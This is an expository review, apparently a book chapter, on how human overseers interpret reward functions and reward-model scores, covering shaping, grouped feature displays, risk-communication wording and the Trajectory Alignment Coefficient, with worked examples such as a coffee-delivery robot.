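### How shaping gets into learned rewards

A learned reward can contain shaping that nobody put there, partly because the training data may not rule it out. Skalse and colleagues worked out what a learner could determine from unlimited data if people chose exactly as the standard formulas assume. Demonstrations by people who are only approximately optimal would leave shaping undetermined. So would comparisons of complete trajectories, as long as the potential is the same at every starting state. Comparisons of arbitrary fragments, including single steps, would remove the ambiguity.

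The way people judge short clips may also introduce shaping. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider a task that costs 1 point per step. Two clips of two steps each have the same total reward, −2, but the agent walks toward its goal in one and away from it in the other, which wastes four steps, two out and two back. Most people would prefer the first clip. The usual learning method assumes that people compare the clips' total rewards, so it can fit this preference only by assigning higher rewards to steps toward the goal.

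If people do judge clips by how far they fall short of the best possible behavior, the result approximates the optimal advantage function. This function gives 0 to the best action in each state and a negative number to every other action, equal to what the agent loses by taking it. Knox and colleagues show that using this function as a reward preserves the best policies and is equivalent to adding a particular kind of shaping to the true reward. They call it "highly shaped" because the agent can find the best action from the immediate reward alone.

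That is convenient for the agent but unhelpful to a reader. Suppose the coffee robot's three routes divide at the kitchen door and the robot can't turn back. In the exact optimal advantage function, the first step toward the hallway gets −6, the first step toward the rug gets −2, and all other steps, including the one beside the laptop, get 0. A reader could work out from these values which way the robot will turn, but couldn't tell that laptops affect its choice.

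Real learned rewards will be less extreme. The analysis assumes that people judge clips in this way. The experiments used computer-generated preferences, though the researchers cite their own earlier work as evidence that this assumption fits human choices better than the usual one.

### What experts got wrong when they wrote rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning write reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a simple game. An agent moves for 200 steps around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

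The reward consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows a reward that matches the task and one that a participant wrote:

| State | Matches the task | Participant's version |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

The participant explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. The reward values match that ranking. But under this reward, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking for the whole game. It earns 0.3 points per step there, or about 60 in total. If it goes for food, it risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing a full point per step until it gets back to the water.

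Fifty-three percent of participants chose a reward function that failed to express the task in at least one grid layout. When food and water were close together, 83% of the reward functions worked, but only 47% worked when food and water were in opposite corners. The same four numbers could work in one grid and fail in another because the distance between food and water determines how many times the agent collects each number.

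Booth and colleagues analyzed what the participants said as they worked. Most (83%) ranked how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One who mentioned this also produced a reward that worked only in the easier layouts. Almost all (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it. Among participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 68% had passed over a reward that did much better with one of three standard algorithms. Hand-tuned weights may therefore reflect what helped a particular algorithm learn as well as what the designer wanted.

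The study tested how people write rewards, not how they read them, and it used a single game. It is still closer to the overseer's task than the research on choosing cars is, because a person who treats each number as a grade for a state when writing a reward will probably do the same when reading one. These participants also knew far more about rewards than most overseers will, had chosen the numbers themselves, and could train agents to see the results.

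### Showing weight times range

The simplest fix is to multiply each weight by its feature's range and show the result, as in the last column of the coffee robot's table. The designer has to calculate the range over whole trips. The progress feature has a weight of 100, but its total is the same on every trip, so its range is 0 and it correctly drops out of the list. If the designer calculated the range over single steps, it would be large and the feature would still appear to dominate.

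The result also depends on which trips the designer includes. If someone locks the hallway, trips vary only from 4 to 6 steps, and the figure for steps falls from 12 to 2. Steps drop from the top of the list to the bottom, although the robot's route and reward function haven't changed. Conversely, including one very long route that no robot would take could make steps look all-important.

Monat handles a similar problem in decision analysis by basing the range on the best and worst values a person would consider realistic, instead of on the options at hand. In one experiment, 42 people used two methods to compare three cars, one of which was $100 cheaper than another but slightly worse on fuel economy and style. The cheaper car scored higher than the other for 14% of people when they used swing weights and ranges taken from the three cars, but for nobody when they used ordinary importance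 weights and ranges they had set themselves. Monat counts the 14% as errors, though a buyer might reasonably prefer to save $100. Monat also built the test around cases where the swing-weight method was likely to do badly. A similar approach could work for the coffee robot, with the owner naming the shortest and longest trips that seem reasonable.

This fix also affects how researchers should test understanding. The feature-ranking test used by Sanneman and colleagues scores answers by the size of the weights, so a reader who learned from the new table that steps matter most in this flat would be marked wrong. Researchers comparing the two displays would need to ask separately which feature has the largest effect on a trip and which has the largest weight per unit. The range experiments don't show whether the new table would help, because their participants were never asked to interpret someone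 else's weights.

### Converting weights to a common unit

Another fix is to express every weight in a unit the reader understands. For the coffee robot, the designer can use steps. The robot will walk up to six extra steps to avoid one step beside the laptop, and up to two to avoid one step on the rug. The hallway route adds 12 steps, which is more than six. The rug route adds two steps and includes three on the rug, which count as six more, so its total of eight is also too many. The reader can predict with little arithmetic that the robot will walk past the laptop.

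Knox and colleagues applied this idea to published reward functions for self-driving cars, which designers had written by hand. If a car earns 1 point per kilometer and loses 20 for a collision, the penalty looks heavy, but a car that crashes every 20 kilometers gets the same score as one that stays parked. The researchers calculated the equivalent distance for nine real reward functions. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still score as well as a parked car. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that never left. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

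Many features could be measured in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure that agencies use to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against costs. But some penalties are hard to convert. A driver who breaks a traffic law may face a fine, time in court or prison. Someone has to choose the exchange rates, and a reader who sees only the converted figures can't tell what the system learned from what the designer assumed. Knox and colleagues used these conversions to find faults in rewards but did not test whether the conversions help other readers.

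### Simplifying the reward before showing it

Neither of these repairs will turn "midpoint 6, goal 4" back into "goal 10". Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed a way to do this automatically. Their method searches the rewards that differ from the learned one only by potential-based shaping and picks the most readable one. They tried two measures of readability. One favors rewards that are close to zero almost everywhere, so that the reader has few numbers to look at. The other favors rewards that change little from one step to the next.

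The three-state task shows how the first measure works. Suppose the method can change only the midpoint's potential. The shaped rewards for the three moves are 6, 4 and −6, and their absolute values sum to 16. Lowering the potential by 6 changes the rewards to 0, 10 and 0, which gives the smallest possible sum, 10, and recovers the original reward. If the midpoint carried a real bonus, no choice of potential could remove it from the loop between start and midpoint.

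Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid, using colored maps of the reward for every possible move. When they disguised a simple reward with shaping, even random shaping, the method recovered something close to the original. It helped much less with rewards that an algorithm had learned from simulated preferences or demonstrations. For rewards learned from preferences, the maps showed the goal somewhat more clearly but were still noisy and hard to understand. The method was more successful on mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. It made the learned rewards much simpler, though some noise remained.

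They argue that the remaining noise is probably a real error in the learned reward, since shaping can't account for it, so an overseer should not dismiss a messy map as a fault of the display. A designer could remove more of the noise by allowing changes other than shaping, but the simplified reward might then lead to different behavior from the original when the environment changes.

Pure shaping preserves the best policy in theory, but it can still make that policy easier or harder for an algorithm to find. An agent trained on the original reward may therefore behave differently from one trained on the simplified version, and may surprise an overseer who has read only the simplified version.

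Jenner and Gleave judged the maps themselves and did not test other readers. A test could show one group the shaped reward and another the simplified one, and ask both whether the agent would still visit the midpoint if a direct path opened. Some examples should contain a real bonus for the midpoint. Otherwise a display that led people to dismiss every midpoint reward would get a perfect score, even though that habit would later cause false acceptances.

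## Full lists of features compared with grouped features

The coffee robot's reward has three features, and a reader can take in three weights at a glance. A robot that works all over a house might have forty features. Putting the weights in a common unit doesn't shorten the list, so the designer has to decide whether to show every feature, leave some out, or merge several into a group with a single number. A full list takes effort to read, while a shorter one leaves out information the reader may need.

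### Experiments that compared types of explanation

In their 2021 proposal, Sanneman and Shah distinguished six types of explanation for a reward. For the coffee robot, they might look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct information | Step −1, rug −2, laptop −6 |
| Subset of the features | Laptop −6 |
| Abstraction (grouped features) | Time −1, hazards −4 |
| Demonstration | A recording of one trip past the laptop |
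| Policy summary | The robot's routes from several starting points |
| Decomposition | The trip's total of −10, split into −4 for steps and −6 for the laptop |

The two researchers then compared a broad range of explanation techniques in the experiments reported in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They tested the techniques on rewards with different numbers of features and measured both understanding and workload.

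Rewards with more features led to poorer understanding and higher workload. Direct information worked well regardless of the number of features, but people reported more workload when it described all or nearly all of the reward. Among the other formats, abstractions supported understanding best. When the reward had many features, workload was also lower with abstractions, and participants rated them more highly.

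These results don't show that grouping is better than a full list. An overseer with an afternoon to check one objective can probably put in the extra effort a full list takes, and the full list is the safer choice. Grouping makes more sense for someone who has to glance at the display while doing something else. If the designer has to shorten the list, these results support merging features over the other indirect approaches.

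The experiments also used sensible groups made by hand, so careless grouping may not bring the same benefit. More information also doesn't always increase workload. Sanneman and colleagues cite studies of AI explanations in which it raised workload, studies in which it lowered workload by giving people something they needed, and others in which it made little difference.

### Several tasks and several agents

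In her 2023 thesis, Sanneman extended the comparison to two other kinds of complexity. Task complexity is the number of tasks a person has to do while receiving the explanation. Team complexity is the number of agents that share the work. An overseer who answers email while checking on one robot faces high task complexity, and an overseer of five robots faces high team complexity.

Together, the experiments again suggested a trade-off between giving people direct, complete information and keeping their workload down. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but they had to suit the domain, the context and the user. For example, "Hazards −4" may be enough for a visitor who wants to know whether the robot is careful, but the laptop's owner needs to know about the laptop specifically.

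Less intuitively, participants rated team scenarios with more agents more positively than those with fewer. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated ones. One robot that carries coffee, collects mugs and empties the bins has to trade off these jobs, so its reward needs weights for all three. Three robots with one job each have shorter rewards, and a reader can consider them one at a time.

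But these ratings were subjective, so like those in the fact-box trial, they are weak evidence of how well people understood. Separate rewards also omit anything that depends on more than one robot, such as two robots meeting in a narrow hallway.

### How an information bottleneck forms groups

Sanneman and colleagues formed groups automatically with the information bottleneck, a method from information theory. It looks for the grouping that maximizes

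I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

Here X is a feature, Y is its reward, and Z is the group that contains it. The letter I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. I(Y;Z) is the grouping's informativeness, or how much the group reveals about the reward. I(X;Z) is its complexity, or how much the group reveals about the particular feature. The designer chooses β, which sets how heavily complexity is penalized.

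Suppose a robot's reward depends on four equally common features. The robot loses 6 points for each step near a laptop or a tablet, and 2 points for each step on a rug or a doormat. If the display gives each feature its own line, each line identifies one of four features, so the complexity is 2 bits. With two groups of two, each group has a probability of ½ before the reader knows the feature, and one of them has a probability of 1 afterwards, so the complexity is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. With a single group, the complexity is 0 because all four features are in the same group. Informativeness can't exceed 1 bit, because the reward has only two equally common values.

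| Grouping | Informativeness | Complexity | Total with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate features | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Laptop and tablet; rug and doormat | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Laptop and rug; tablet and doormat | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| All four together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Merging the features with equal weights halves the complexity without losing any information about the reward, so that grouping has the highest total. Merging the laptop with the rug reduces complexity by the same amount, but readers then can't tell whether a feature in either group subtracts 6 points or 2. The best grouping is the same for any β between 0 and 1. Above 1, the penalty for complexity outweighs the value of the information, so the method puts all four features in one group.

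Real weights are seldom exactly equal. If the four weights are −6, −5, −2 and −1, every even split into two groups preserves exactly 1 bit about the reward, because mutual information depends on whether rewards differ and ignores how far apart they are. Sanneman and colleagues therefore evaluate groupings by their distortion, which does take the size of an error into account:

D = average of (Ŷ − Y)²

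Ŷ is a reader's best guess of a feature's reward given its group, which is the group's average reward. If the designer merges the laptop with the tablet and the rug with the doormat, the averages are −5.5 and −1.5. Every guess is off by 0.5, so the distortion is 0.25. Merging the laptop with the rug and the tablet with the doormat gives averages of −4 and −3. Every guess is then off by 2, so the distortion is 4, only slightly less than the 4.25 from merging all four.

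These averages make sense only because all four features count steps. The designer has to convert features with different units to a common unit before grouping them.

### Tests of the groupings

Sanneman and colleagues used this method to make the maps they showed to participants. In the grid task, people had to move from a start square to a goal on a 5 × 5 grid and collect as much reward as they could. One version had a smooth reward, which was +1 at one square and fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, to a minimum of −1. The other had a random reward between −1 and +1 on each square. The method merged the squares into one to eight regions, and a heat map showed each region's value.

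The color task used 122 colors. In the smooth version, a color's reward was the amount of blue in it. In the other version, the reward jumped between eight bands of blue, so two almost identical shades could be worth 0.5 and −0.5. Participants saw a heat map of the colors and then planned a path through a separate grid of colored samples.

Good groupings tend to have less distortion as they become more complex, which makes the effects of distortion and complexity hard to separate. The researchers therefore also ran the method on irrelevant targets, such as a square's column or the amount of red in a color. A map with two groups based on red had average blue values of 0.43 and 0.47, so the reader had two groups to learn but gained almost no information about the reward.

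After the researchers excluded incomplete responses and people who failed attention checks, each task had 45 participants. The table shows Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. An asterisk marks statistically significant correlations.

| Reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
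|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97* | −0.63* | 0.23 |
| Grid, random | −0.83* | −0.68* | 0.53* |
| Color, smooth | −0.47* | Weak | 0.24 |
| Color, with jumps | −0.40* | Weak | 0.18 |

The link between complexity and workload was less consistent than the link between distortion and feature ranking. It was significant for only one of the four rewards separately, but for both tasks when the researchers pooled each task's two rewards and allowed for differences between individuals. In the grid task, the workload score started at about 80 for a map with a single region and rose by about 34 points with each additional bit of complexity.

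Part of the link between distortion and feature ranking follows from the design. If a map gives two squares the same value, the participant has no basis for ranking one above the other. The scores are also hard to interpret because, even for a grid map with no distortion, the fitted line predicts a feature-ranking score of only 0.35. This is close to the 0.33 that someone would score under the published formula by getting half of the comparisons right. The scores followed distortion too closely to have come from guessing, so the correlations are more informative than the level of the scores.

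Sanneman and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak policy results in the color task. Some people found the best path by luck, even with a useless map. The heat map was also separate from the grid where people planned their path, so they had to look up each sample's color on the map and apply its value to the grid. In the grid task, the values were already on the squares.

The workload scores fit the second explanation. In the color task, the fitted workload for a map with no detail was about 156, which is 76 points higher than for the grid. Two more bits would add 67 points in the grid. The tasks differed in other ways too, but where the designer puts the groups may matter as much as how many there are. For the coffee robot, a floor plan with the penalties drawn on it would probably be easier to use than a separate list of groups.

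Grouping features shortens the list of weights, but the reader still has to work out the route, even on a floor plan. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati's *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler* instead proposes simplifying the agent's model of its task, to help people who can't follow as much reasoning as the agent does.

The version of the information bottleneck used in these experiments needs a reward for every possible input. This is easy to supply for 25 squares or 122 colors but impossible for a language model's reward model, which can score any text. Sanneman and colleagues still consider simplified explanations of such rewards a promising direction and point to approximate methods that might scale. They also warn that workload may not keep falling as groups get broader, because past some point a vague explanation could take more effort to interpret than a detailed one.

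### Exceptions inside a group

Readers of a grouped display will naturally assume the group's number applies to every member. Suppose a household robot loses 6 points for each step near a vase, a lamp or a mirror, but only 2 points for each step near a sleeping cat. The designer puts all four under "fragile things" and shows the average, −5. An owner who cares about the cat more than the lamp would see nothing wrong and might approve the reward, which would be a false acceptance.

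Distortion is a poor safeguard against this error because it averages over all the members:

| Group | Average shown | Distortion | Error for the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and 3 objects | −5.0 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| Cat and 19 objects | −5.8 | 0.76 | 3.8 |

In the larger group, the reader is more wrong about the cat, but the distortion is only a quarter as large. To catch such cases, a designer should look at the largest error in each group as well as the average.

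The problem is worst when the designer groups features by what they are. If the robot also gives rugs and doormats a weight of −2, a method that groups by reward will put the cat with them. That group has no obvious name, but a reader who sees its members listed may well ask why the cat is there. "Fragile things" is a much better name, but it gives the reader no reason to ask about the cat. Designers therefore have to choose between groups that are easy to name and groups that are accurate, unless related features happen to have similar weights. Related features did have similar weights in the experiments' smooth rewards, and in both tasks feature understanding followed distortion more closely for those rewards than for the irregular ones. Sanneman and colleagues take this as some evidence that smooth rewards are better suited to grouping.

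A display can keep the detail one click away, as is often suggested in reply. *Are We On The Same Page?* argues for hierarchical explanations in teams of humans and robots because earlier methods had not considered how much detail to share. Such a display could start with "fragile things −5.8" and open into the full list. This works for readers who already have a question about the cat, but others have little reason to click because −5.8 looks reasonable.

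The robot-arm study by Merker and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people will look beyond what a display shows them. The researchers told participants about all four objectives and reminded them before each condition. When the robot then named one feature it was unsure about, most people reported concentrating on that feature in their demonstrations. They handled the other features less consistently than in the other conditions, which suggests that they paid less attention to them. Reported workload barely changed, at 25.6 with the explanation and 28.1 without guidance, perhaps because moving the arm by hand took the same effort either way. People inspecting a reward may behave differently from people giving demonstrations. But if people pay less attention to features they have just heard are important, they are unlikely to attend to features inside a closed group.

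A full list shows every feature, but readers may still miss an important one. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw prediction models that behaved identically. The experiments varied the number of input features and whether people could see how the model worked. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting a sizable mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This evidence is indirect, since participants were reading a prediction model and not an objective. It still suggests that readers could miss an important feature in a 40-line list.

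A designer can address both problems by keeping the group and naming the exception, as in "fragile things −6, except the cat, −2". This adds a few words, but readers see the exception even if they don't suspect there is one. Showing the range, "−6 to −2", is even shorter and at least gives readers a reason to open the group. No direct evidence supports either format, and both work only when exceptions are rare. If the weights are as irregular as those in the random grid, almost every feature is an exception, and the full list would be better.

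## Scores and probabilities, and how large a preference looks

A reward model for a language model has no list of features that a designer could print or group. It turns a prompt and a response into a single score, so an overseer may have little to look at except numbers such as 2.0 and 1.0. Readers can easily misjudge how strong a preference those numbers represent. Converting the scores into a probability helps, but how the designer words that probability also affects how strong the preference looks.

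### From scores to probabilities

The formula that developers usually fit when they train a reward model on comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. With the logistic function written out, the predicted probability that a person will prefer a response scoring r₁ to one scoring r₂ is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Scores of 2 and 1 differ by 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability that the higher-scoring option is preferred is 1 ÷ 1.37, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 also differ by 1, so they give the same probability. But 2 looks twice as good as 1, while 12 looks only 9% better than 11. Ratios of scores are meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, where 20 degrees isn't twice as warm as 10.

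The zero point can also differ between prompts, because training compares only responses to the same prompt. A cooking answer that scores 12 is therefore not necessarily better than a legal answer that scores 2, though someone reading a column of scores would probably think it is.

Differences between scores do have a meaning, but equal steps in the difference don't produce equal steps in the probability:

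| Score difference | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |

The first point of difference in score adds 23 percentage points to the probability, and the fifth adds only about one. Each point multiplies the odds by 2.7.

The formula works for trajectories as well, with each one's total reward as its score.

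### Describing the same change in different words

Suppose developers retrain a reward model to favor honest answers over flattering ones. For a typical pair, the score difference grows from 2.2 to 2.9, so the predicted share of people choosing the flattering answer falls from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100. The developers could also accurately report that this share has halved, that it has fallen by 5 percentage points, that it has gone from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, or that the share choosing the honest answer has risen from 90% to 95%.

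The Making Numbers Meaningful review graded the evidence on most of these choices. The table applies its findings to the reward model, though the original experiments were about treatments and side effects:

| Wording | Alternative | Effect of the wording in health research | Grade | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Half as many" | "5 in 100, down from 10 in 100" | The change seems larger | Strong | 2 |
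| "Half as many" | "5 in 100, down from 10 in 100" | People are more willing to act | Strong | 17 |
| "3 more in 100" | "13 in 100, up from 10 in 100" | People worry less | Moderate | 2 |
| "5 in 100, down from 10 in 100" | "1 in 20, down from 1 in 10" | People calculate the difference better | Strong | 5 |
| "5 in 100" beside "4 in 100" | "1 in 20" beside "4 in 100" | People calculate better | Strong | 4 |
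| "Fewer choose the flattering answer" | "More choose the honest answer" | More people choose the treatment | Strong | 3 |

Most of these findings concern how large an effect seems to people or what they intend to do. Neither has a correct answer, so researchers can judge whether a description exaggerates only by comparing it with another description of the same numbers.

#### Relative and absolute differences

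In 14 of the 17 findings on willingness to act, people were more willing when shown the relative difference, and the other three showed no significant effect. An overseer who reads that retraining halved the appeal of flattery is therefore more likely to approve the new reward model than one who reads "5 in 100, down from 10". The relative wording is most misleading when the starting figure is small, because a fall from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 is also a halving.

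Benda and colleagues found weak evidence that relative differences help people pick the most effective of several treatments, and weak evidence that people are better at calculating the absolute difference when given a pair of percentages. A relative figure might therefore help an overseer rank several candidate reward models that all started from the same baseline. To judge whether any of them has improved enough, the overseer needs the pair of percentages.

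The finding about "3 more in 100" matters when developers report harms. Suppose the retraining also raised the predicted share of people who would choose a rude answer from 10 in 100 to 13 in 100. A developer could truthfully write that flattery has halved and rudeness is up by 3 in 100, which would make the benefit look large and the harm look small. Reporting both changes as before-and-after rates avoids this.

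#### "1 in X" and mismatched denominators

When the score difference is about 5.3, a predicted 0.5% of people would choose the lower-scoring response. A display could give this as "1 in 200" or "5 in 1,000". Across seven experiments, *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective* found that people perceive a probability as bigger and more alarming in the first format. In one of the lottery studies by Pighin, that format put people off a lottery even when it was worth more on average than the alternative, a sure loss. An overseer who reads "1 in 200" may therefore reject an acceptable reward model.

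The "1 in X" format also makes comparisons awkward, because the denominator changes with the probability. Suppose one reward model predicts that 1 in 20 people would choose the flattering answer, and another predicts 4 in 100. A reader who looks only at the first number in each rate will think the second rate is higher, although 4% is less than 5%.

Matching denominators help with calculation, as Ancker and colleagues found, but their effect on how large a difference seems is less clear. Benda and colleagues drew no conclusion from three experiments. In one, icon arrays reduced the influence of mismatched denominators, especially for people reading in a foreign language. In another, people worried less about rare side effects when the rates were out of 100 instead of 1,000. In the third, the size of the denominator made no difference.

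#### Gains and losses

A report can describe the same change as a modest-sounding gain ("the share choosing the honest answer rises from 90% to 95%") or as a loss avoided ("the share choosing the flattering answer falls from 10% to 5%"). In the health studies, more people chose a therapy when the message described its benefit as a lower chance of something bad. The evidence for this effect is graded strong, although one of the three findings, from a small study, showed no effect.

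Overseers often choose between a reward model they know and a new one whose effects are less certain. Benda and colleagues report moderate evidence that stressing gains makes a risky therapy more attractive when the alternative is certain to be bad, but that stressing losses does so when the alternative is certain to be good. An overseer may not know whether the old reward model is good or bad, so the evidence doesn't clearly predict how stressing gains or losses would affect the choice.

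Giving both figures is the safest option. In one highly credible experiment, people were better at identifying the best treatment when they saw the percentage of patients who died, with or without the percentage who survived, than when they saw only the percentage who survived.

### The wording that readers will probably understand best

For scores of 2 and 1, these findings support a sentence such as "In 100 comparisons like this one, people would prefer the first response in 73 and the second in 27". This wording uses one denominator, gives both sides, and makes clear what the 100 refers to. Trevena and colleagues recommend naming the group that a percentage refers to, because "the chance is 10%" leaves readers to guess what it is 10% of.

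Including the word "comparisons" may matter more than choosing between "73 in 100" and "73%". Rates like "73 in 100" mainly help people calculate, so an overseer who only has to read the figure could understand "People would prefer the first response in 73% of comparisons" equally well.

Other descriptions of the same pair are likely to mislead. "Twice as good" is wrong. "People would choose the first response 2.7 times as often as the second" and "46% more often than by chance" are correct, but because they are relative figures, they will probably make the preference look stronger. "9% better", from the scores of 12 and 11, will make it look weaker. These are all predictions from health research.

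### What the 73% refers to

The figure of 73 out of 100 comes from putting two scores into a formula. An overseer could assume that someone ran 100 comparisons and counted 73 wins, just as some fact-box readers took "out of 100" for a sample size.

The reward model gives the first response the higher score every time. The 27% is a prediction of how often people will prefer the second response, though readers might also mistake it for how often the reward model will favor that response. Training on these scores will consistently push the language model toward the first response.

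A prediction of 73% can stand in for a measured rate only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that people prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time across all the pairs for which the model predicts 73%. A developer can check this by collecting new comparisons. If people choose the higher-scoring response in 122 of 200 pairs with predictions close to 73%, the measured rate is 61%, and the display should show "predicted 73 in 100, measured 61 in 100". Even a calibrated 73% could mean either that 27% of people always prefer the lower-scoring response or that everyone prefers it 27% of the time.

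The conversion also depends on how developers trained the reward model. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used two training methods to learn how much weight a racing game's reward should give to progress along the track. Both used the same 1,429 comparisons, which favored faster laps. The standard method, which fits the Bradley-Terry probabilities, gave progress a weight of 0.5. Soft-TAC, which is designed mainly to rank the laps correctly and is little affected by comparisons it can't fit, gave it a weight of 7.0.

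With that weight, any score difference due to progress is 14 times as large. A difference of 1 would become 14, raising the probability the formula gives from 73% to more than 99.9999%. Yet agents trained with the larger weight drove faster, averaging about 271 seconds per lap instead of 278. So a reward can be better for training an agent but unsuitable for displaying probabilities.

### A single score for agreement with a person

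A probability describes one pair of responses or trajectories. To judge a whole reward function, an overseer needs to know how well it matches a person's preferences over many pairs. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues proposed a summary score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the designer checks whether the reward function puts each pair in the same order:

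TAC = (A − D) / √[(A + D + T_R)(A + D + T_H)]

Here A is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and D is the number on which they disagree. T_R is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and T_H is the number that only the person considers equal. The score runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

Suppose the person and the reward agree on 12 of 15 pairs (80%) and disagree on three, with no ties. The score is (12 − 3) ÷ 15 = 0.6, which many readers will probably take for 60% agreement, making the reward look worse than it is. Without ties, the share of pairs in agreement is (1 + TAC) ÷ 2, so a score of 0 means that the person and the reward agree on half the pairs. If the reward had tied the three remaining pairs instead of reversing them, the two would still agree on 12 pairs, but the score would be 12 ÷ √(15 × 12), or 0.89.

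The score avoids some of the problems with lists of weights. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change it, and neither does potential-based shaping, as long as the two trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions. The reward that looked like "midpoint 6, goal 4" would therefore score the same as the original reward of 10 for the goal.

But a single number can't show which pairs people and the reward disagree on. In an example from the 2025 paper, a car earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, more than a parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked. Their preferences would match the reward on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the TAC is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. An overseer who knew that this meant 83% agreement might approve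 the reward without learning that it scores a car that crashes on a tenth of its trips above a parked one.

### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 people who had studied reinforcement learning or used it in their work. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, the grid game for which experts had struggled to write good rewards. Participants first watched clips of 12 trajectories in the order a "domain expert" had supposedly ranked them. They then chose between two reward functions, four times with each of three displays: the reward functions alone, the functions with their TAC scores, and the functions with their scores and a chart comparing the two rankings.

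| Display | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, TAC and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements in choices and workload were statistically significant. With the rewards alone, more than half of the participants did no better than chance, and one complained of having to "guess what will happen". Three participants chose correctly every time without the score. The abstract reports a 41% increase in success, which is a relative difference. The absolute increase was 28 percentage points.

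The test favored the score in two ways. First, the researchers, rather than a human expert, ranked the trajectories by how long the agent avoided hunger. They used the same measure to decide which reward was better, so the score pointed participants toward the right answer almost by design. Second, the wrong answers were very bad. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward avoided hunger for an average of less than two of the game's 200 steps.

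Participants could also succeed without understanding either reward, or even the scale, because they only had to choose the higher score. Someone who took 0.6 for 60% would still have known it was better than 0.3. Most participants said the displays with the score improved their understanding, but the study didn't test whether they did. The study also didn't measure false acceptance, because one of the two rewards was always the better choice. An overseer with a single reward that scores 0.6 has the harder task of deciding whether that is good enough.

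Eight of the 11 liked the display with the chart best, and one explained that it showed exactly which trajectories were out of order. Two liked the score alone least, because it summed up too much in one number. But adding the chart raised success by only two percentage points, so the main argument for including it is that people liked it.

### Tuning eight weights

The 2026 study gave practitioners a harder task. They had to set all eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. The weighted features include distance from the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and tried to find weights that matched the researcher's choices.

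All 11 participants had a master's degree or doctorate. Five worked without the TAC score and six with it. Both groups saw each clip's new total reward whenever they changed a weight, so those without the score had the same information but had to count for themselves, pair by pair, how often the reward agreed with the expert.

The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights. When people had the score, the spacecraft landed on the pad in 63% of test runs on average, compared with 20% without it. Average workload was 2.8 with the score and 4.1 without. Tuning still took a lot of work in both groups, averaging 44 rounds of changes with the score and 50 without.

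The averages conceal how much the results varied from person to person:

| Group | TAC of the final reward | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 0.24 | 0% |
| Without the score | 0.41 | 0% |
| Without the score | 0.61 | 0% |
| Without the score | 0.64 | 99% |
| Without the score | 0.68 | 0% |
| With the score | 0.42 | 0% |
| With the score | 0.62 | 100% |
| With the score | 0.73 | 17% |
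| With the score | 0.75 | 60% |
| With the score | 0.76 | 100% |
| With the score | 0.81 | 99% |

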